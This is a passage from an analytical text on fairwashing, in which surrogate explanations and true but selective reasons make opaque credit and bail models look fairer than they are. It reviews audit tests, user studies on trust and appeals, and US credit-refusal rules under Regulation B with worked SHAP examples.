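A second study, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), tested four kinds of opaque model on four datasets. The surrogates included simple weighted sums. The last column of the table gives the fidelity these sums kept when they showed less than half of the model's unfairness, on any of four unfairness measures.

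| Prediction | Groups compared | Model's approval gap | Surrogate's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, US census | Women and men | 16–17 points | over 92% |
| Taking up a savings offer, Portuguese bank | Ages 30–60 and all others | 9–10 points | over 96% |
| Rearrest, Broward County | Black and white defendants | 24–28 points | over 81% |
| Credit card default, Taiwan | Women and men | 2–3 points | over 90% |

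These surrogates matched the model almost as closely as surrogates the team had fitted for fidelity alone, so no one could have told the two apart by their fidelity scores. The Taiwanese result matters less than the others because there was hardly any gap to hide. High fidelity is also easy to reach when a model nearly always gives the same answer. If a bank approves only 4 per cent of applicants, the rule "refuse everyone" has a fidelity of 96 per cent and no approval gap.

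Flattering surrogates mostly remained effective for people and models they were not made for. Their fidelity and unfairness were similar for people whose data the team had held back. In one test on the census data, a surrogate made for a neural network matched it 95 per cent of the time and matched three other kinds of model 93 to 95 per cent of the time. A misleading summary could therefore still look accurate after an institution updated its model.

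Since fidelity gives so little warning, Aïvodji and colleagues proposed measuring the risk directly. They consider all the surrogates of a given kind that reach a chosen fidelity $\tau$ and find the smallest and largest approval gaps among them:

$$\Bigl[\min_{g:\,\text{fidelity}(g)\ge\tau}\text{gap}(g),\;\max_{g:\,\text{fidelity}(g)\ge\tau}\text{gap}(g)\Bigr]$$

If every surrogate in the set has a gap close to the model's, an institution can't choose one that makes the model look fairer, but a wide range lets it choose almost any gap it likes. This range comes from predictive multiplicity, which applies to surrogates as much as to the models they imitate. The range was wider for the census data than for the Florida data, which is consistent with the lower fidelity of the surrogates that made the model look fairer in Florida.

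In the example of 1,000 applicants, a surrogate with a fidelity of at least 96.5 per cent could show any gap from 1.7 to 67.2 points. To show the largest gap, it refuses everyone in group B and approves five extra people in group A. Real rules are too simple to produce every value in between. But the upper end shows that a closely matched surrogate can also make a model look much worse than it is, which matters when a critic fits the surrogate.

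Other researchers have shown that variants of LIME and SHAP, like these surrogates, can understate a model's unfairness. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that when several explanations fit the same decision, a provider whose interests differ from the recipient's can pick the one that serves its own interests. The bank could do this when it decided whether its letter should mention debt or income.

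All these results come from public datasets, and none of the studies found a real institution fairwashing. The results show that fairwashing is possible but not how common it is.

### True statements that can defend either decision

Some misleading accounts cite a fact about people in general instead of imitating the model. *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision* (Zhou and Joachims, 2023) studied justifications of this kind. For example, a justification could be that people with a certain charge and a certain number of earlier convictions are significantly less likely to be arrested again than defendants overall. Each justification mentioned at most two or three facts about the person's record or charge, never race, sex or age, and anyone could check it against public data.

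The researchers used 4,937 people from ProPublica's data as the public record and looked for justifications for decisions about another 1,235. For 846 of these, or 68 per cent, they found a valid justification for calling the person high-risk and another for calling them low-risk. For example, someone may have few earlier convictions, which suggests low risk, but face a charge that suggests high risk.

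They then counted how many decisions each of four systems could defend:

| System | Decisions with a valid justification |
|---|---|
| COMPAS scores, simplified to low or high | 91.5% |
| Always right about who would be arrested again | 91.7% |
| Sorts people by race | 88.2% |
| Decides at random | 83.2% |

A defendant can confirm that such a justification is true and still learn almost nothing about how the system decided. It is a pseudo-explanation even though it is accurate. Zhou and Joachims assumed that people would be satisfied with it but did not test this.

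Comparing many cases helps less than one might expect. When the researchers checked everyone to whom a given justification could apply, they found that COMPAS had given the same decision to 67 per cent of them on average, compared with 62 per cent for the racist system and 50 per cent for the random one. No obvious cut-off separates a dishonest justification from an honest one that is too simple, because simple statements always have exceptions.

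The clearest sign came when the researchers took the auditor's role and wrote their own justifications, which could mention race. The figure rose from 62 to 92 per cent for the racist system, but only from 67 to 69 per cent for COMPAS. This comparison required only records of the people and the decisions, with no explanation from the institution. But the racist system was deliberately crude, so a model that uses race indirectly, through several weak proxies, would probably produce a much smaller increase.

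### Comparing the surrogate with the model group by group

The most direct way to counter fairwashing is to measure fidelity separately for each group instead of relying on one score for everybody. In the example of 1,000 applicants, among those the model refused, the surrogate wrongly approves none of the 300 in group A but half of the 70 in group B. Comparing those two figures exposes the problem.

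*Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) turns this comparison into a test. For each group, an auditor calculates how often the surrogate approves people the model approved, and how often it approves people the model refused. The test combines the differences between the groups into one number and raises an alarm if that number passes a threshold. The auditor needs only the applicants' files, the decisions they received and the surrogate, not access to the opaque model. In one experiment on the Florida data, halving the gap that a surrogate showed roughly quadrupled the number.

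A surrogate can understate the gap without setting off the alarm, though. Suppose that in both groups it approves a share $T$ of the people whom the model approved and a share $F$ of those whom the model refused. A group with approval rate $p$ under the model then has the rate $Tp+F(1-p)$ under the surrogate. Subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives

$$\text{gap}_{g}=(T-F)\,\text{gap}_{f}$$

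With $T$ at 95 per cent and $F$ at 10 per cent, a real gap of 36.7 points appears as 31.2. The surrogate's ordinary mistakes shrink the gap, even though it treats both groups alike and nobody has manipulated it. Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely rule out this kind of understatement while the model is unfair.

Choosing the threshold is also difficult. For one model with a gap of 21.4 points on the Florida data, a surrogate that showed no gap could pass the test at a loose threshold. With the threshold halved, the fairest-looking surrogate that passed showed a gap of 10.7 points. The team treats this as evidence that the test is hard to evade, but a surrogate that shows half of the real gap could still mislead a regulator. A strict threshold can also flag honest surrogates, because they too can be much less accurate for one group, as they were for the law students.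 The test therefore gives an auditor reason to ask questions, but only weak evidence of fraud.

### Counting the decisions

Anyone who can run this test already has the applicants' files, their groups and the model's decisions, so they can calculate the approval gap among those applicants without the surrogate. This is a simpler way to find out whether a gap exists, and Zhou and Joachims also recommend it. It requires a representative sample, since people who complain about a decision may not resemble the other applicants. The test is useful for finding out whether an institution gave a misleading account.

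Counting does not show why a gap exists. A surrogate can help by suggesting a possible cause, such as a rule about postcodes, which someone with access to the model can then test. Popoola and Sheppard argue that no post-hoc method can certify that a model reasons about different groups in the same way. That seems right for anyone who sees only inputs and outputs, but an explanation that falls short of certification may still help an investigator find the cause.

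Institutions can also manipulate audits of outcomes. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) considers a company that gives an auditor fairer answers than its real model would. This is easier when the auditor submits test cases than when they collect decisions from the people who received them, because the company cannot quietly change a refusal an applicant already has in writing.

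## Experiments on how explanations change what people believe and accept

An auditor who has a model's decisions can count them to check for unfairness, but loan officers, judges and applicants usually have only the explanation. The harm a misleading explanation does therefore depends on how they react to it. Psychologists and computer scientists have run experiments to test whether explanations make people feel that they understand a model, lead them to accept an unfair one, or discourage them from appealing.

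### Feeling able to predict a model

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues adapted the procedure Rozenblit and Keil had used with zippers and can openers to study an opaque model. Participants played private lenders on a made-up website where strangers ask for loans. The model, a random forest of 100 decision trees, used seven facts about each borrower to estimate the risk of a missed payment, and SHAP generated the explanations. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, with values that raised a borrower's estimated risk shaded red and values that lowered it shaded blue. For example, having three or more dependants lowered one borrower's estimated risk by 7 percentage points.

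The researchers first gave 107 online participants five minutes to study the model's estimates without explanations. The participants then explored the explanations, wrote out how the model worked, answered eight questions about what it would predict, and saw the correct answers. After each step they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A 4 meant knowing how much each input matters compared with the others, and a 7 meant knowing the effect of every value and how the values interact. Another 40 people skipped the first step and did the rest on a video call with a researcher.

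| Average rating after | Online | With a researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the estimates alone | 4.33 | |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| Writing out how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| Answering the eight questions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| Seeing the correct answers | 3.64 | 3.73 |

On average, the online group got 2.66 of the eight questions right and the other group got 2.85. Guessing would have produced 1.86. These low scores suggest overconfidence, though they are a slightly unfair test of it because six of the questions asked which fifth of the range from 0 to 100 per cent an estimate would fall into, and someone could know which inputs matter most without being able to answer that. The stronger evidence is that the online group got most of the questions wrong without noticing. Their ratings stayed level while they answered and fell by a whole point when they saw the results.

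People's ratings of how well they understand household devices fall somewhat when they simply rate themselves again. Here the online ratings hardly changed over two repetitions, so repetition probably doesn't explain the final drop. But bad news about a test would lower most people's ratings, even those of people who had judged their understanding sensibly.

The evidence that explanations cause the feeling of understanding is weaker. That feeling rose by only 0.42 points on average when the SHAP table appeared, and everyone had seen the bare estimates first, so some of the rise could come from spending longer with the material. Everyone who took the test had already seen the explanations, so the experiment can't show whether SHAP also improved people's actual understanding.

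Participants on video calls lowered their ratings as soon as they had to write an explanation, while most online participants did not. The video-call group also spent longer on it, 10.9 minutes compared with 6.7. A loan officer working through a queue of applications is probably more like the online group, and nobody checks the officer's guesses about the model.

An explanation may affect people even if it has no content. Eiband and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, gave 30 people a prototype app that offered nutrition advice. One group got no explanations, another got real ones, and a third got placebic explanations, which have the form of a reason but carry no information. People trusted the app about as much with placebic explanations as with real ones, though with so few people the experiment could easily have missed a difference.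 Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak report in *Unintended Effects of Algorithmic Transparency* that even the prospect of an explanation can make people feel that they understand an algorithm.

### The same illusion about judges and doctors

People can also feel that they understand how a decision is made when nobody has explained it to them. In *The Human Black-Box* (2022), Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner asked about 400 people in each of three experiments how well they understood the way a human expert or an algorithm makes a decision. Half of the participants rated their understanding straight away, and the other half first had to explain the process in detail.

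| Task | Decision-maker | Rated straight away | Rated after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a defendant's risk of reoffending | Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| | Algorithm | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Assessing video interviews | Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| | Algorithm | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Diagnosing disease from a scan | Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| | Algorithm | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Participants thought they understood the humans much better than the algorithms, unless they had first been asked to explain how the humans make decisions. Different people gave the ratings in the two columns, so the drop can't come from rating twice, which is an advantage over Chromik and colleagues' design.

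Bonezzi and colleagues propose that the illusion comes from projection, in which people imagine how they would decide and assume that the judge decides the same way. To test this, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge whether a defendant will reoffend, and told others that ordinary people find it very hard. Explaining the judge's reasoning then lowered ratings by 1.38 points in the first group but by only 0.48 in the second. For the algorithm, the drops were 0.72 and 0.91, too close to count as different. In another experiment, people who had first listed how they differ from a radiologist showed a smaller illusion about the radiologist, but again no clear change for the algorithm.

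These results complicate the case against simple explanations, because people feel they understand a judge's reasoning without any explanation, even though it can be as opaque as COMPAS. Replacing an algorithm with a person could therefore make decisions feel clearer without making them easier to check. The results also suggest that someone who gets a letter from a bank saying "Your debts are too high for your income" may fill in the rest of the process from her own common sense, since many people would reason that way if they were deciding on a loan. None of these experiments tested that, since none gave participants an explanation.

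### Law students and a misdescribed bail model

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether a surrogate could persuade people with legal training to accept a model they would otherwise refuse. They recruited 47 American law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, and showed them the 37 kinds of information recorded in a dataset of about 32,000 defendants. The students said which kinds a bail model should use and which it should ignore. Race and sex topped the list to ignore, while earlier time in jail and missed court dates topped the list to use.

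The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, with separate rules for black defendants. One of these rules classed a man as risky if he did not pay rent. They also built three surrogates that closely matched the model but mentioned different inputs. The model was itself a short list of rules, so the researchers could show some of the students how it really worked and find out what they thought. In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw one description and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

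| Description shown | Mentions race and sex | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First surrogate | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second surrogate | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third surrogate | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The 41 students were split across four descriptions, so each percentage is based on about ten people, and the difference between 70 and 88 per cent could be due to one or two students. But the difference between the descriptions that mentioned race and those that did not is far too large to be due to chance, and the students' written reasons also focused on whether race and sex appeared.

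A surrogate can leave out race and still match a model that uses it because other inputs carry much of the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani put a limit on how much accuracy this costs. Write $L(g,f)$ for the share of cases in which a surrogate $g$ disagrees with the model $f$, so that fidelity is one minus $L$. Then

$$L(g^{+},f)\;\le\;L(g,f)+2\varepsilon_R+\varepsilon_A$$

Here $g$ is the best surrogate that may use any input, and $g^{+}$ is one that has to look acceptable to the reader. $\varepsilon_R$ is the share of cases in which the best acceptable-looking model, however complex, disagrees with $f$. $\varepsilon_A$ is the extra disagreement from describing that acceptable-looking model with acceptable rules only. If the three quantities on the right are 1, 2 and 0.5 per cent, some acceptable-looking surrogate disagrees with $f$ in at most 5.5 per cent of cases. Stronger proxies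 for race reduce $\varepsilon_R$ and make it easier to hide race without losing fidelity.

The students objected to race and sex when they saw them in an explanation and accepted the model when they did not, which is sensible if they had reason to believe the explanation. They do not seem to have had an illusion of understanding. The instructions warned them that the explanations showed only correlations, not causes, but few people would take that to mean that the model might be using race. The experiment is good evidence that a false description can lead people to accept an unfair model even when they know what to look for. It is weaker evidence about what simplicity adds, because the model and all three surrogates were short lists of rules.

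The remaining six students could ask for further descriptions, such as how the model treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few to prove much, but the result makes sense, because a rule list that leaves out race can mislead people only until they ask about race. The result also depended on the tool giving accurate answers.

### True details about a model that fails every black man

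The misleading surrogates in the bail study gave a false picture of the model. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested whether true information could also mislead people. They take the term "trust junk" from earlier work and use it to mean material that makes a model more convincing without helping anyone assess it.

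The model predicts that black men who graduate from law school will fail the bar exam and that all other graduates will pass. On records of about 20,000 people who took the exam in the 1990s, it is right 93.7 per cent of the time, while predicting that everybody passes would be right 94.8 per cent of the time. Since the two rules differ only over black men, the model must be wrong about more black men than it is right about.

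The researchers recruited participants online, and 83 passed an attention check. Each looked at eight candidates, along with the model's prediction for each, and said who would pass. They saw one of three displays:

- 28 people saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the system;
- 27 people saw all of this and statistics on the model's accuracy;
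- 28 people also saw charts of how the candidate compared with others on each measure, and short profiles of the three most similar candidates in the records.

Everything on the screen was correct, but the researchers had chosen it to mislead. The charts of grades and class rank suggested that the model used this information, although it used only race and sex. The screen showed the similar candidates' actual exam results instead of the model's predictions for them, which made it harder to see that the model predicted every black man would fail. The researchers also left out measures that would have exposed the model, such as how much weight it gave each input.

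People who saw the fullest display agreed with the model on 82.6 per cent of the candidates, compared with 69.5 per cent for the other two groups. Following the model also accounted for more of their mistakes (89.3 per cent against 75.3 per cent). They were more satisfied with the explanation, and they trusted the model more than people with the sparsest display did, with average trust scores of 25.3 and 16.8. The group that saw only the extra accuracy statistics averaged 20.1, which did not differ significantly from either score.

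These effects are fairly large, and the statistical tests make chance an unlikely explanation. The evidence that the extra material made the model seem fair is much weaker. Participants answered four questions about racial bias, sex bias, bias in general and ethics, each on a scale from 1 to 7. Only the answers about race differed significantly between the displays (*p* = 0.035). The average score for racial fairness was 3.9 with the sparsest display and 4.8 with each of the others. If the displays had no real effect on any of the four answers, and the answers were independent, at least one difference would still look significant about 19 per cent of the time.

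The extra material may still have affected answers to the other three questions. All the averages moved towards fairness, and a comparison of two groups of 28 can reliably detect only differences of about three quarters of a standard deviation or more. A larger experiment could well find smaller effects on all four questions, or show that the result for race was a fluke. For now, the study gives stronger support to the claim that irrelevant details make people follow and trust an unfair model than to the claim that they make it look fair.

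The participants' written comments were consistent with their ratings. Of the 28 people who saw the sparsest display, 12 mentioned a possible problem with race or sex, and fewer did so in each of the other groups. Even with the sparsest display, most people didn't mention such a problem, although the model had failed every black man they saw. Only three of the 83 participants came close to naming the information that drove the predictions, and none got it completely right. One person wrote that the model "has no racial or gender bias".

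Eight of the 28 people with the sparsest display also said that important information was missing, again more than in either of the other groups. Of these experiments, this one probably comes closest to testing whether a feeling of understanding makes people stop searching. People who had more to read noticed fewer gaps, although the added material contained no information about what the model did. But Correll and colleagues did not ask participants how well they understood the model. People may have stopped looking because they felt they understood it, because the charts tired them, or because a system with so many statistics seemed well managed.

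Each addition to the display was a different kind of information, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having more to read from the effect of seeing particular content, such as similar candidates who had passed. An accuracy of 93.7 per cent is also relevant in a way that a university's name is not, because someone who doesn't know how many candidates pass has some reason to follow a model that is nearly always right. But the group that saw accuracy statistics without charts did not follow the model much more than the first group, so a sensible response to high accuracy can't explain the whole result.

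All 83 people saw the same unfair model, which leaves open whether the extra details would have raised trust in a fair one just as much. *The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024) made the equivalent comparison between correct and incorrect answers. AI systems answered questions about pictures that they were given sometimes in colour and sometimes in black and white, while the 160 participants always saw the pictures in colour. Half of the participants read only the answers, and half also read the systems' explanations. The study used questions that each system answered correctly in colour and incorrectly in black and white.

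One system said that the season in a photograph was autumn "because the trees are green and the grass is dry", although it had received the photograph only in black and white. The researchers expected explanations like this to help people work out that the system could not see colours. Instead, explanations generally made the systems seem more competent, whether or not they had received the colours. The systems were small and are now outdated. Newer ones would make fewer of these mistakes, but the remaining mistakes might be harder to notice because people would have less reason to check.

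### Explanations that help people notice unfairness

Some explanations do make people wary. In the bail study, the surrogate that mentioned race and sex alongside respectable inputs persuaded almost none of the students who read it, so the respectable inputs did not distract them from race and sex.

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) compared models that used a protected trait (direct bias) with models that used a proxy for it (indirect bias). Explanations helped people detect direct bias but not indirect bias. In both cases, explanations also tended to make people agree more with the model's biased decisions, so people sometimes followed a bias they had noticed. Telling participants about the model's bias, or about the link between the proxy and the trait, helped with indirect bias.

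Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, showed more than 160 people four kinds of explanation for predictions based on the COMPAS data. Some kinds made the model seem less fair, while others increased people's confidence in its fairness. The best kind depended on the problem, because an explanation that reveals a fault in the whole model may not reveal unequal treatment of two similar defendants. People's earlier opinions about whether algorithms can be fair also influenced their reactions.

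In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024), participants guessed people's occupations from short biographies with the help of a model whose explanations highlighted some of the words. When the highlighted words had an obvious link to gender and none to the job, participants more often overruled suggestions that fitted a gender stereotype. When the words seemed relevant to the job, participants followed the model and reinforced its stereotyped mistakes. Neither kind of explanation helped them tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

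People react to what an explanation mentions, and most seem to recognise race or sex as a bad reason when they read it. Explanations can therefore alert people to unfairness as well as lull them. This is of limited use when an institution leaves out the words that cause suspicion, or when a decision relies on proxies, because a postcode or a history of renting looks like an ordinary fact about a borrower or a defendant. Readers can also reject a fair decision because its explanation contains a suspicious word.

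### Appealing against an unfavourable ruling

The participants in the experiments so far judged models that decided about other people. A study from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that they themselves had received an unfavourable court ruling, made with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, gives the averages on scales from 1 to 7:

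| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process is reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI works) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The sample is about ten times the size of Correll and colleagues', and the intention to appeal dropped substantially. But people given an explanation still leaned towards appealing, since their averages remained above the middle of the scale. Participants also had nothing at stake. A real appeal takes time and money, and a real defendant may have a lawyer who takes a different view of the explanation.

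The lower intention to appeal may be a sign that explanations strengthen trust and legitimacy, as the press release presents it, but the result would look the same if explanations were discouraging people from appeals they ought to win. The release describes three groups that differed in the explanation they got, and mentions no comparison between sound and unsound rulings or between faithful and misleading explanations.

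An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose 1,000 people receive unfavourable rulings, 200 of which are wrong, and 600 people would appeal if they got no explanation, spread evenly over the right and the wrong rulings. Now suppose explanations reduce the number of appeals to 450. This could happen in at least two ways:

| | Appeals against wrong rulings | Appeals against right rulings | Wrong rulings that nobody challenges |
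|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 120 | 480 | 80 |
| Explanations deter everyone equally | 90 | 360 | 110 |
| Explanations help people spot mistakes | 150 | 300 | 50 |

The total falls by the same amount in the last two rows, but 30 more people live with a wrong ruling in one and 30 fewer in the other. An experiment could distinguish these cases by giving some participants a ruling with a mistake that a careful reader could find, then comparing how much the explanation reduced appeals against good and bad rulings. Without that comparison, a fall in appeals is evidence that explanations make people more accepting, but not that they protect unfair decisions.

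The effect of an explanation probably also depends on whether the decision favours the person receiving it. In an online experiment with 929 people, the psychologist Pfeuffer and co-authors varied whether an AI system's allocation of resources favoured the participant and how transparent the system was. A favourable outcome was the strongest predictor of whether people found the system fair and accepted it. Everyone in the Dublin study had received an unfavourable decision, which suits research on appeals because people seldom have a reason to challenge a decision in their favour. But if a bank surveys all its customers about its explanations, their answers may mostly reflect whether they got a loan.

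### Whether the feeling of understanding does the work

The idea that people accept unfair decisions because they feel they understand them is mostly an inference. Experiments have usually measured either the feeling of understanding or people's trust in unfair models and intention to appeal, but not both. Chromik and colleagues asked people how well they understood a model but did not ask them to accept or reject an unfair decision. Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether people would trust an unfair model but did not ask how well they understood it.

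The little evidence on the link between understanding an explanation and seeing the decision process as fair suggests that it may be weak. In *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021), people rated how understandable an explanation was, how fair the decision process seemed and how trustworthy they found the decision-maker. Ratings of fairness and trustworthiness were strongly correlated (0.78), but the correlation between understandability and fairness was only 0.23 and not statistically significant. People who found the explanation clear did tend to feel properly informed. The sample was small, so the study could have missed a modest link between understandability and fairness.

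In the same study, people who knew more about AI tended to rate the process as fairer (a correlation of 0.35) and the decision-maker as more trustworthy (0.48). They were therefore not more sceptical on average, though their trust may have been justified.

The Dublin researchers point to a different mechanism. They found that explanations increased trust by making the process seem fairer. The strongest factor was feeling respected, which accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the relationship between explanations and trust. These figures are suggestive at best, because they come from statistical patterns in people's answers and the researchers did not vary respect on its own. The mechanism is still plausible, since a person who receives a letter of explanation learns that somebody took the trouble to write to her, and she may accept the decision for that reason even if she understands none of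 the explanation.

If explanations persuade people mainly by seeming respectful or authoritative, warning people that they understand less than they think would not make them much harder to mislead. A complicated explanation could also be as reassuring as a simple one, which fits Correll and colleagues' result from adding charts. An experiment could compare the two mechanisms by explaining a flawed decision to people and varying the clarity and courtesy of the explanation separately.

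None of these studies directly shows that unfair decisions stand when fewer people challenge them. This has to be inferred, because participants judged invented or historical cases and no real decision depended on their answers. Research on real cases has not filled this gap, at least in the UK. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) reviewed evaluations of AI in the justice system and found none that examined the effects on people whose cases had been sorted, advised on or decided by an AI-assisted process in the UK.

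## Reasons given for credit refusals in the United States

Lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, so credit refusals show how short explanations work in real decisions. The requirement comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a 1974 law that forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age, national origin and some other traits. Regulation B sets out the detailed rules, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that administers it, publishes an official commentary explaining them.

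### What the letter has to contain

Once an application is complete, the lender has 30 days to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses credit, it must either give its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them (Federal Reserve Board, 2011). The reasons must be specific. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), which represents low-income consumers, points out that a lender cannot simply write that she fell short of its internal standards or scored too low.

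The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, also requires the reasons to accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and it bars the lender from leaving out a principal one. For example, a bank could not give an applicant's debts as the reason if its model had marked her down for her ZIP code.

However, a lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". If its scoring system counts the age of the applicant's car, it must say so, but it doesn't have to explain how a car's age relates to repaying a loan. The commentary also advises that more than four reasons are "not likely to be helpful". A letter can meet these requirements even if the applicant can't tell from it what would have got them the loan.

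### Reading reasons off a scorecard

The rules suit scorecards, the points tables that lenders have used for decades. The commentary describes two ways to choose the reasons for refusing an applicant who scores below the pass mark. The lender can compare her points on each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. It then names the factors on which she fell furthest short.

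| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 35 | 30 | 32 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 22 | 15 |
| Income | 15 | 20 | 22 |
| Total | 60 | 72 | 69 |

Compared with people who just passed, a refused applicant is 12 points short on credit history and 5 short on income, so credit history is listed as the first reason for refusal. Compared with all applicants, she is 5 points short on credit history and 7 short on income, so income is listed first. The regulation accepts either method.

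The order of the reasons therefore depends on the comparison, even for a simple scorecard. But a point always has the same effect on the total, because a scorecard only adds points together. Twelve more points for history would raise her score from 60 to 72 whatever her income.

### When the inputs interact

In many machine-learning models, the effect of one input depends on another. Suppose a second lender also has a pass mark of 70 but uses a model that produces these scores:

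| | Long credit history | Short credit history |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 100 | 50 |
| Low income | 60 | 40 |

A high income adds 40 points for someone with a long credit history but only 10 for someone with a short one. No scorecard with separate points for income and history could reproduce the scores for all four combinations of income and history, so the lender can't use such points to identify the reasons for a refusal. It can instead use SHAP to divide a difference in scores among the inputs.

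Take an applicant with a low income and a short history, who scores 40. Compared with someone who scores 100, she has lost 60 points. Changing the history first lowers the score from 100 to 50, and changing it after income lowers the score from 60 to 40. SHAP averages the two possible orders:

$$\text{history}=\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(100-50)+(60-40)\bigr]=35$$

$$\text{income}=\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(100-60)+(50-40)\bigr]=25$$

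The shares add up to 60, and the lender can truthfully report that her short credit history was the main reason. A longer history alone would raise her score to 60, and a higher income alone would raise it to 50, so the lender would refuse her either way. She needs both, which would raise her score to 100. But if she reads the 35 as points on a scorecard, she will expect a longer history alone to raise her score to 75, enough for the loan.

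Most letters do not include the numbers, so the applicant is more likely to conclude that fixing the first item listed should help most. It would, but not enough to get her approved. The letter fails Ylikoski's standard because it leads her to a wrong prediction, even though the reason is accurate and the arithmetic is correct.

### A different comparison gives a different main reason

The 35 and the 25 came from comparing the applicant with the only kind of person who passes. Regulation B also lets lenders compare her with all applicants. Suppose this lender mostly attracts well-paid young people, and 100 people apply:

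- 20 have a high income and a long history;
- 10 have a low income and a long history;
- 60 have a high income and a short history;
- 10 have a low income and a short history, like her.

When the applicant is compared with each of the first 20 people, history accounts for 35 points of the difference and income for 25. The next 10 differ from her only in history, which accounts for 20 points. The 60 differ from her only in income, which accounts for 10 points. Averaged over everyone, history accounts for 9 points and income for 11. Income is now the main reason, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed.

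The choice of method matters even when the comparison group is fixed. The calculation above swaps her values for those of other applicants. Another standard version of SHAP uses the average scores of real applicants whose values match hers. At this lender, people with low incomes average 50, people with short histories average about 48.6, and all applicants average 60. This version therefore gives history 10.7 points and income 9.3, so history is again the main reason. LIME, which gives most weight to files like hers, would also rank history first, because a longer history would add 20 points to her score and a higher income only 10.

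Explanation methods can disagree about the same prediction, which Krishna and colleagues called the disagreement problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had often run into it. The team then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. They checked whether the methods picked the same most important inputs, ranked them in the same order and agreed on whether each input raised or lowered the prediction. The methods often disagreed, and data scientists tended to settle the conflicts with improvised rules of thumb.

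With only two inputs, a lender would probably list both, and the order would do little harm. The choice of method matters more when a model has fifty inputs and the letter has room for four reasons, because it then determines which factors the applicant hears about. The commentary accepts any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of its two example methods, but this standard is hard to apply when the two examples give different reasons. A lender could choose the method that produces the least embarrassing list, and an applicant with a single letter could not find out.

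### What the advice takes for granted

An applicant may also treat the reasons for her refusal as advice. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, a 2020 paper by Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, groups the reasons in American credit letters with counterfactual explanations because both name a few inputs and leave out the rest. Both are useful only if several assumptions hold, and lenders seldom state those assumptions.

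Explanations that tell a refused applicant what to change assume that she can change one input without changing others. But an applicant who raises her income by moving to a better-paid job also resets her years with her current employer, which the model may count too. These explanations also assume that the lender can put different changes on a common scale. Whether two more years of credit history count as a smaller change than $5,000 more income usually depends on how much each input varies across the data, which doesn't show which change would be easier for her.

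Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan also question the assumption that the inputs matter only for the loan. An applicant could raise her income by dropping out of a course to work longer hours, which may leave her worse off even if she gets the credit. The advice also assumes that the model will stay the same, which is doubtful for credit history, since a long history takes years to build and the lender may replace its model in the meantime. It further assumes that increasing a favorable input never hurts her chances, and that the only outcomes are approval and refusal. A lender might instead approve her at an interest rate that she can't afford.

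Lenders could try to meet these objections by tailoring the reasons to each applicant, but they would then need to know a good deal about her job, family and plans, which she may not want to share with a bank. Tailoring would also give lenders more discretion over which true reasons to mention. The paper uses examples to show how letters can mislead, but it does not measure how many people follow the advice and fail.

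### True reasons that conceal a proxy

The letter can also fail to reveal a difference between groups. Suppose that half of the second lender's American-born applicants have a high income, as do half of those born abroad. Eighty per cent of the American-born applicants have a long credit history, but only 40 per cent of those born abroad do, because American credit records rarely include loans repaid in other countries. If income and credit history are unrelated within each group, the lender approves 40 per cent of the American-born applicants and 20 per cent of those born abroad.

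The model does not use applicants' birthplaces. Every refused applicant can receive a truthful letter that cites income, credit history or both, and neither sounds like a reason to complain. In an experiment on biased models, explanations alone also did not help people notice proxies, which are inputs that can stand in for a trait such as birthplace.

The lender may have a good defence if a short credit history predicts missed payments equally well in both groups, because the gap would then reflect a real difference in risk. But a short history could also be a poor guide to people who repaid loans abroad for twenty years. Someone would have to compare how the two groups repay to find out, and nothing in the letters would prompt anyone to do so.

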